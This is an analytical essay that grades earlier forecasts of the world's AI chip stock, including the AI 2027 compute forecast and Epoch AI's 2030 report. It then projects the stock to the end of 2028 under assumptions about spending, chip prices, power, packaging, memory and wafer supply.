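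The size of the remaining error depends on whether "globally available" means chips sold or chips running. Dean's forecast of 18 million is 10% below the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but about 12% above the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running.

Nvidia's sales suggest that Dean underestimated growth in computing power because chip production grew faster than he expected. Leaving out the H20, as his definition requires, Nvidia sold 2.4 times as much chip area in the first three quarters of 2025 as in the same quarters of 2024, while speed per unit of area rose only 1.2-fold. For the whole industry that year, Dean had expected chip area to grow 1.6-fold and speed per unit of area to rise 1.4-fold. Speed rose less than he expected because Blackwell uses much the same manufacturing process as the H100, but the extra production more than made up for this.

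The gap probably widened in 2026. If additions kept growing at Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold a year, companies sold about 22 million H100e in the first three quarters, almost as many as the 25 million Dean expected for the whole year. The stock would then have reached his year-end forecast of 40 million about three months early.

One outside forecast looks too low. The estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, was 64.8 million H100e. If sales keep to the trend through the end of 2026, the stock will be about 53 million by then, and companies would have to add only 12 million in all of 2027 to reach the estimate. On the same trend, they would add almost that many in the last quarter of 2026 alone. Only three people had contributed to the estimate, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general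 believed.

### Power and the leading company's share

Dean also forecast how much of the stock the leading AI company would use. For July 2025 to February 2026, he predicted it would use 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 1.7 million, also about 9% of the chips sold. This is one of the forecast's best results, since the share had to nearly double from 5% at the end of 2024 for it to be right.

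Dean's power forecast was too low, and would have been even with the right number of chips. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 830 watts per H100e. The estimate from Epoch AI's figures was about 1,160 watts per H100e, excluding cooling. For an actual H100 in a data center, Dean allowed 1,000 watts, while Epoch AI allows about 1,450 before cooling.

### How the authors graded it

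In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that growth in computing power was "mostly on pace," with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

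Progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace when each category of prediction is weighted equally. Weighting the 15 individual predictions equally raises the average to 75%, and seven of the 15 concern computing power. Computing power was thus one of the scenario's more successful subjects, and the counts above support that conclusion. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are mainly interested in what AI can do.

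The authors now expect growth in training compute to slow. But Dean's production figures still predate Nvidia's detailed announcement of Rubin in March 2025. The forecast includes a note about this.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Chips were one of four possible limits, along with power, data and the time that signals take to travel between chips. The chip forecast works roughly like this:

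1. Production of AI processors grows 30–100% a year. TSMC had recently expanded CoWoS, its main packaging process, at rates in that range. TSMC also expected AI server demand to grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips after allowing for price increases.
2. There must be enough wafers for those processors. TSMC was making between 100,000 and 330,000 advanced wafers a month. With growth of 5–20% a year, that adds up to 10–37 million wafers by 2030, and about 20% of them go to AI chips.
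3. Newer chips do more per wafer. The resulting world stock could perform between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ operations a year.
4. One company gets only part of this and uses about 80% of its share for training. An appendix estimates that the largest training run could use 26% of the world's chips, with a range from 16% to 40%.

The result is 100 million H100e, with an 80% interval from 20 million to 400 million. The arithmetic shows that this is the number of chips available to a single training run, not the world total. Epoch AI calculates that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100e, and says the 100 million could power one of 9 × 10²⁹. If those 100 million chips are 26% of the total, the world has about 385 million. The same chapter also mentions a world total of 100 million, which is the amount needed for the smaller run if one company could get 20% of it.

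### The starting stock in Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at the start of 2024 at between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100e. Its later sales data give 1.6 million, or up to 2 million allowing for chips sold before 2022. Both figures are near the bottom of the estimated range.

The main discrepancy is again in the estimate for Google. The 2024 report estimated that Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e in TPUs, while the later data show about 210,000 by the end of 2023. The earlier estimate relied on an analyst firm's figure of 2 million TPUs for 2023, about twice the later count. It also assumed that between 10% and 90% of fifth-generation TPUs were the powerful v5p. In the later data, the v5p's share was under 2% by the end of 2023.

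Dean's estimates for the same date aren't an independent check, because he compared his figures for individual owners with the ranges in Epoch AI's report and was reassured that they fell in the middle.

Epoch AI compared chips by their 16-bit speed in 2024 and by their 8-bit speed later, but this change caused little error in the starting stock. Amazon's Trainium2 is an example of how it could have caused more. The only speed available was for a cluster of 100,000 chips and did not specify the number format, so the cluster could have been worth either 66,000 or 33,000 H100e. Epoch AI's later ratio of about 0.67 H100e per chip matches the higher figure.

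### What happened to packaging and memory

The growth range was too low from the start. According to Epoch AI's report, TSMC could package 14,000–15,000 wafers a month with CoWoS in December 2023 and was expected to reach 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024. That is growth of about 130% in one year, above the range's maximum of 100%. Memory volume was also expected to double or triple in 2024, partly because manufacturers were converting lines that made ordinary memory.

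Chip sales also exceeded the near-term projection. The report cited expectations that 1.5–2 million H100s would be sold in 2024, and Epoch AI later counted 2.7 million, including H200s.

The longer-term forecast of 385 million H100e by 2030 requires the stock to grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 a year from the middle of the 1.5–3.5 million range at the start of 2024. The stock grew more than threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. The forecast may have allowed for faster growth in the early years, so its 2030 figure is not necessarily too low. But with about 42 million H100e sold by September 2026, the stock could reach 385 million by the end of 2029 even if it only doubled each year from then on.

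Epoch AI was right about which inputs were scarce. It later estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Dean had put the wafer share for 2023 at no more than 3%. If the two figures are comparable, the share quadrupled in two years, faster than his figure of 1.65-fold growth in chip area would suggest.

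Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* calculates these percentages starting from estimated chip sales, so they aren't fully independent of the chip counts. But the gap between 90% and 12% is too large for an ordinary error in the sales estimates to reverse the conclusion.

A later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, similarly concludes that current growth can continue until 2030 and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

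### What a short record can show

Only one full calendar year has passed since Dean's forecast, and a much simpler method would have done about as well. In early 2025, Epoch AI published a trend showing the stock of Nvidia computing power growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Applying that rate to Dean's figure of 8.5 million for the end of 2024 gives 19.6 million a year later, slightly closer to the actual count than his forecast of 18 million. So there is no evidence yet that his analysis of packaging and memory made the forecast more accurate.

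One year is also too short to tell good growth rates from bad ones. If two forecasts start from the same stock, and one grows 2.25-fold a year and the other 3.3-fold, they differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.2 after three. The counts also contain errors, so a 10% gap between a forecast and a count isn't strong evidence against the forecast. The count for the end of 2027 will be a much better test.

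The two forecasts erred in the same direction, but their errors were not independent, because both relied on statements from TSMC and SK Hynix. Those companies were more cautious about growth than their customers turned out to be. A forecaster who relies on the same suppliers today could repeat the mistake, or could overcorrect for it just as growth slows.

Epoch AI's interval for 2030 will be hard to grade even when that year arrives. Its top is 20 times its bottom, so a fairly poor forecast could still contain the true value. A single success is also weak evidence of good calibration. Suppose two forecasters are equally likely to have made this forecast, and one's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time while the other's do so only 50% of the time. If this interval contains the truth, the chance that the better forecaster made it rises only from 50% to 62%.

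## Projecting the stock to the end of 2028

The simplest projection starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and multiplies by the same yearly factor, g, three times:

stock at the end of 2028 = 20 million × g³

Epoch AI has published three growth rates, which imply a stock at the end of 2028 of about 240 million H100e at 2.3 times a year, 310 million at 2.5 times and 720 million at 3.3 times. The next table shows how much the projection also depends on the starting date, the delay before chips run, and the number format. All figures in the table are in millions of H100e.

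| Growth per year | Sold, from 20 million at the end of 2025 | Sold, from 42 million in September 2026 | Running, one-quarter delay | Running, two-quarter delay | Sold, counted at 16 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.3 times | 240 | 270 | 200 | 160 | 190 |
| 2.5 times | 310 | 330 | 250 | 200 | 240 |
| 3.3 times | 720 | 620 | 530 | 400 | 540 |

The last three columns start from the end of 2025. Nvidia's Rubin chip is worth 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16 bits, so the 16-bit column depends on what share of the H100e added in 2027 and 2028 comes from Rubin chips. The column uses a share of half, which is a guess.

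Starting from September 2026 narrows the range, but only because the starting figure of 42 million is itself an extrapolation that assumes sales grew 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The column therefore adds no new evidence.

The growth rate affects the projection most. Going from the lowest rate to the highest triples the result, while the choice of delay or number format changes it by 20–45%. Retirement has little effect, since the chips that will be more than four years old by the end of 2028 amount to only 6.7 million H100e.

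The 2.5-fold annual growth rate applies to quarterly additions, not the stock. Voronoi puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e. If sales grow at that rate, companies will sell 33 million in 2026, 82 million in 2027 and 206 million in 2028, bringing the stock to about 340 million. The tests below use the lower path, which reaches 310 million and adds 187 million H100e in 2028. A shortage of money, power or factory capacity that rules out this path would also rule out the higher one.

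Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold a year. Over three years, that would compound to 97-fold growth, compared with 18-fold for 8-bit operations. The 4.6-fold pace probably won't last, because buyers can switch to Blackwell racks only once.

### The price of an H100 equivalent

Computing power has been getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 cost $12,000 in 2022, or about $38,000 per H100e, and an H100 cost $25,000. A B300 cost about $17,000 per H100e in late 2025. From the A100 to the B300, a dollar bought about 31% more computing power each year, in line with Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about 30%.

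At the B300's price, 187 million H100e would cost $3.2 trillion. That is too high, for two reasons. Google and Amazon pay much less per H100e for their own chips, so the average for all chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 was about $13,300 ($60 billion divided by 4.5 million). And prices should fall further by 2028:

| Price assumed for 2028 | Per H100e | Cost of 187 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| B300 in late 2025 | $17,000 | $3.2 trillion |
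| Average chip in late 2025 | $13,300 | $2.5 trillion |
| B300, after three years of the price trend | $7,700 | $1.5 trillion |
| Average chip, after three years of the price trend | $6,100 | $1.1 trillion |

Rubin could reach that price early. A Rubin that sold for $68,000 would cost $7,700 per H100e at 8 bits, even though the chip would cost almost 60% more than a B300. At 16 bits it would cost about $17,000 per H100e, the same as a B300 today, so a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic would see no fall in price.

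These prices cover only the chips. Servers, networks, buildings and power equipment add a lot to the total. The 13 million H100e sold in 2025 cost roughly $180 billion at the average price, while the hyperscalers' capital spending (what they pay for buildings and equipment) was $416 billion. If that ratio holds, $1.1 trillion of chips in 2028 would imply about $2.7 trillion of capital spending.

### What planned spending would buy

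Analysts expect less than half of that. A chart from the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. The forecast then stays flat until 2030. Vanguard groups the 2026 figure with actual spending, although the year isn't over.

Spending forecasts can be turned into chips with a short formula:

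growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

For 2026 this gives 1.87 × 1.3, or about 2.4, close to the recent trend of 2.5. For 2027 it gives 1.8, and for 2028 it gives 1.4. The next table adds up the results. Its last column uses a faster improvement of 56% a year, the rate in 2025, when the hyperscalers' spending rose 1.7-fold and additions of computing power rose 2.7-fold.

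| Year | Capital spending | Stock at year end if a dollar buys 30% more each year | Stock at year end if it buys 56% more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 52 million | 59 million |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 112 million | 145 million |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 196 million | 292 million |

So the consensus spending forecast would cover about 200 million H100e if prices follow their long-run trend, and almost the whole middle path if 2025's improvement were repeated twice more after 2026. That improvement came partly from buyers moving to Blackwell and Google's newer TPUs, and chips may also have taken a larger share of spending. Rubin could produce a similar jump, at least at 8-bit precision, but three such jumps in a row seem optimistic.

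Even if spending stopped growing after 2026, the stock would reach about 150 million H100e by the end of 2028, because the same money would buy 42 million in 2027 and 55 million in 2028. Epoch AI also makes the general point that flat spending can still enlarge the stock for years.

At the other extreme, growth of 3.3 times a year would add about 500 million H100e in 2028. If prices follow their long-run trend, this would require roughly $7 trillion of capital spending in one year. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The first table's projection of 720 million H100e is therefore implausible unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

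The spending forecast is the weakest part of this calculation. The hyperscalers buy things other than AI chips, and other companies buy AI chips too. Smaller clouds and other businesses already account for 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so the world's spending could grow faster than the hyperscalers'. Analysts' forecasts have also been far too low recently. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. If the forecast for 2028 is too low by the same proportion, actual spending will be $1.8 trillion.

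### Whether the companies can raise the money

Until now, the hyperscalers have mostly paid for chips and buildings out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they invest any of it. Epoch AI found that from spring 2023 to early 2026, cash spending on property and equipment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

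The date differs by company. Oracle had already crossed when Epoch AI published the analysis in June, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The combined date moves by a quarter or so if the trend starts earlier or allows for seasonal swings. Epoch AI describes these as simple extrapolations. They don't account for the possibility that AI revenue will make cash flow grow faster.

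If both trends continued for two more years after the crossing, the companies would be spending 1.9 times their operating cash flow in late 2028 and would have to find nearly half of the money elsewhere. Analysts' consensus forecast is for much slower growth in spending, from $777 billion to $1.2 trillion in two years. That is 24% a year, almost exactly the rate at which cash flow has been growing, so the forecast implies that the hyperscalers' spending will stop growing faster than their cash flow after 2026.

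The companies have started to raise outside money. FactSet (2026) describes all five as turning to debt, new shares and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Alphabet's $85 billion would cover less than six weeks of the hyperscalers' spending in 2026. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier.

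However, all five companies are profitable, and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves. In a case study of Anthropic published in August, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. That seems right for 2026 and probably for 2027. But the middle path would require about $2.7 trillion in 2028 if prices follow their long-run trend, and lenders would have to supply much of it before knowing how much the 2026 chips had earned.

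### Power

OpenAI needed about 1,090 watts per H100e at the end of 2025. At that rate, 310 million H100e would need about 340 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The United States uses a bit under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so this could not be built in three years.

Chips keep getting more efficient, though. If power per H100e falls as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the total in 2028 is about 125 gigawatts:

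| End of year | Stock sold | Power for the whole stock | Power per H100e added that year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 20 million | 22 GW | |
| 2026 | 50 million | 39 GW | 570 W |
| 2027 | 125 million | 70 GW | 410 W |
| 2028 | 312 million | 124 GW | 290 W |

For the average efficiency of the whole stock to improve 1.4-fold, new chips have to improve by more, because the old ones keep running. Blackwell chips need 830–880 watts per H100e, so new chips have probably already missed the 2026 target of 570 (last column), unless Google's TPUs are much more efficient. A Rubin could meet the 2028 target if the chip and its share of the server and network needed no more than about 2,600 watts, 16% more than for a B300 in a GB300 system. If instead every chip sold from 2026 to 2028 were only as efficient as a B200, the stock would need about 265 gigawatts.

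Not all of the stock would be running by then, and a one-quarter delay before chips start running lowers the power needed from 124 gigawatts to about 99. If prices follow their long-run trend, consensus spending would buy a stock of about 200 million H100e, which would need 78 gigawatts at the same efficiency.

Even on the optimistic assumption, data centers would have to add 55 gigawatts for AI in 2028 alone, more than twice the 23 gigawatts that BloombergNEF counted under construction worldwide in September 2025.

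It would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of power, with capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100e, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The cost per gigawatt is a better guide to future sites, because the campus's Trainium2 chips use a lot of power for the computing they do. At that price, 55 gigawatts would cost $1.7 trillion, which is less than the $2.7 trillion estimated from chip prices but more than the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect.

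Published construction plans reach only to early 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the planned growth of about 50 sites. The largest were Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, and a campus in Cedar Rapids developed by QTS, with 3.5 million by November 2027. The last figures for each site add up to about 30 million H100e by April 2028. This total leaves out several of OpenAI's planned Stargate sites, which had no figure.

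The planned 30 million H100e is about a quarter of the 125 million sold by the end of 2027 under the middle path. Epoch AI's database covered 26% of the world's running computing power in March 2026. If it covers a similar share of future sites, the plans imply a running total of about 115 million, close to the middle path. But its coverage was rising quickly, and at 40% the same plans would imply only 75 million.

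Developers can take a site from empty land to operation in less than two years, so many of the buildings for 2028 wouldn't have appeared on a list made in June 2026. This is a serious gap because 60% of the chips in the middle path are sold in 2028. The plans also don't allow for late grid connections or for sites blocked by local opposition. Either would slow growth more in 2028 than in 2027, because companies will have used the easiest sites first.

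### Packaging and memory

According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited chip production in 2025, and packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these are outside estimates of what it could package at the end of each year:

| End of | Wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
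| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |

The first three rows are the ones Epoch AI used. The last row deserves less trust because it comes from VoxBooster, a statistics page that cites TSMC and the trade publication Digitimes.

Epoch AI estimates that about 600,000 wafers of packaging capacity were available for the chips of 2025, which works out to a little over 20 H100e per wafer. At that rate, 187 million H100e would take more than 700,000 wafers a month, ten times the capacity at the end of 2025. If computing power per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year, the rate Dean assumed for chip area in the AI 2027 forecast, the number needed falls to 300,000 a month. To reach that, TSMC would have to expand its packaging capacity about 1.75-fold a year from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2028, which looks difficult but possible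 because it is slightly slower than TSMC has been expanding.

Memory supply is tighter. Epoch AI found that memory's share of what chip designers spend on components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Micron put the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. VoxBooster, citing TrendForce and SK Hynix, puts it at $54.6 billion for 2026 and describes the year's supply as sold out.

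The sales trend closely matches a rough estimate based on memory. A B300 has about 280 gigabytes of memory, which at $15 per gigabyte costs $4,200, or about $1,660 per H100e. At that price, $54.6 billion buys enough memory for 33 million H100e, the same number that the trend gives for 2026. The match is partly luck, since TPUs and older chips have different amounts of memory and memory prices may have changed. But it makes it unlikely that sales in 2026 were far above the trend.

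For 2028, the same ratio would require an HBM market of about $310 billion, nearly six times as large as in 2026. But if every chip sold in 2028 were a Rubin with no more memory than a B300, at the same price per gigabyte, $89 billion would be enough. Computing power would then grow much faster than memory, so a memory shortage might barely show up in the H100e total even while it held back inference considerably.

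### Wafers and orders

Processors were plentiful in 2025, when AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers. On the middle path, additions in 2028 would be 14 times those of 2025. If computing power per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold each year, the chip area needed would grow 5.7-fold. That would take the equivalent of 69% of the advanced wafers made in 2025, or 40% of those made in 2028 if output grows 20% a year. Makers of phones and ordinary processors would have to give up much of their share, or TSMC would have to add capacity faster. Dean expected wafers to become the main limit after 2027, and on this arithmetic he was probably about right.

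TSMC is building faster, but mainly for the years after 2028. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. The money is for four more factories that will make chips at 2 nanometers and below, and TSMC hasn't decided how soon they will start. It is also converting existing 5-nanometer factories to 3 nanometers, which should help sooner.

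In January TSMC expected its AI business to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2026 to 2030. If each dollar of that revenue brings 30% more computing power every year, the amount added annually would roughly double each year, and the stock would reach about 215 million H100e by the end of 2028. This is close to the 200 million projected from consensus spending, although the two projections start from different companies' forecasts. In July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, declined to update the figure but said it was getting stronger.

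Wei also explained why TSMC builds less than its customers request. He believes each customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truths together is not a truth," because several chip designers may order chips to serve the same AI company. TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers. Its caution made earlier forecasts too low, so its January figure is better read as a cautious estimate than as a ceiling.

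Chip sellers are more confident. Broadcom predicts that its AI chip revenue will double in 2027, according to Fierce Network. If performance per dollar improves by the usual 30%, Broadcom would sell 2.6 times as much computing power as in 2026, slightly above the trend. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026, well above the 70% growth in hyperscaler spending.

### Published projections for 2027 and 2028

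Few people have published forecasts of the world's stock after 2026. For the end of 2027, Dean's forecast is 100 million H100e and the Metaculus forecast is 65 million. Both now look low, since the middle path gives 125 million and the consensus spending forecast, combined with the long-run price trend, gives about 112 million.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold that year, because spending on AI was growing about 70% a year and chips were getting cheaper. It warned that rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed after 2026, and it has not made a detailed forecast.

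OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100e. That is more than the world had bought by the end of 2025, and about a sixth of the middle path's total for 2027.

### The case for fast growth and the case for slowing

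Demand is the best reason to expect growth to continue. Epoch AI found that token use appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce tokens. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, whereas a glut would have lowered it. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and its backlog of orders nearly quadrupled, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a commentary for investors. Google raised its spending plan for the year to $195–205 billion.

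The leading AI companies are also spending more of their own money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the annual growth in such spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, which has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If both trends held for two more years, the two companies together would spend about $1.1 trillion in 2028, enough to justify a very large part of the middle path.

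But that sum is also a reason to expect growth to slow. The money would have to come from customers or investors, and Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026 was running at $30–45 billion a year. That revenue had tripled in a single quarter, a rate Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they can't keep quadrupling their computing power unless the industry's total spending more than doubles every year. Epoch AI argues that spending could grow that fast from about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

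A sharper objection is that buyers already have more chips than they can use. Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, estimates in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that more than $200 billion of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. Some of that is the normal wait for installation. Nvidia's chip sales in the quarter to October 2026 were about $88 billion, so a one-quarter delay would leave nearly that much hardware not yet running. Zitron's figure would mean a delay of more than two quarters, longer than Epoch AI assumes. If he is right and the delay lasts, fewer than 200 million of the middle path's 310 million H100e would be running at the end of 2028, and buyers would have good reason to order less before then. Rising rental prices are evidence against a glut, but a shortage of finished buildings would also raise them.

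A stock of 200–300 million H100e sold by the end of 2028 seems most likely. Reaching the bottom of that range would take little more spending than analysts already expect, and they have been raising their forecasts. Reaching the top would take either much more spending or a few more years of computing power per dollar improving as fast as it did in 2025. In that range, growth would slow from about 2.5 times a year in 2026 to between 1.5 and 2.2 times in 2028, limited first by money and memory and later by electric power.
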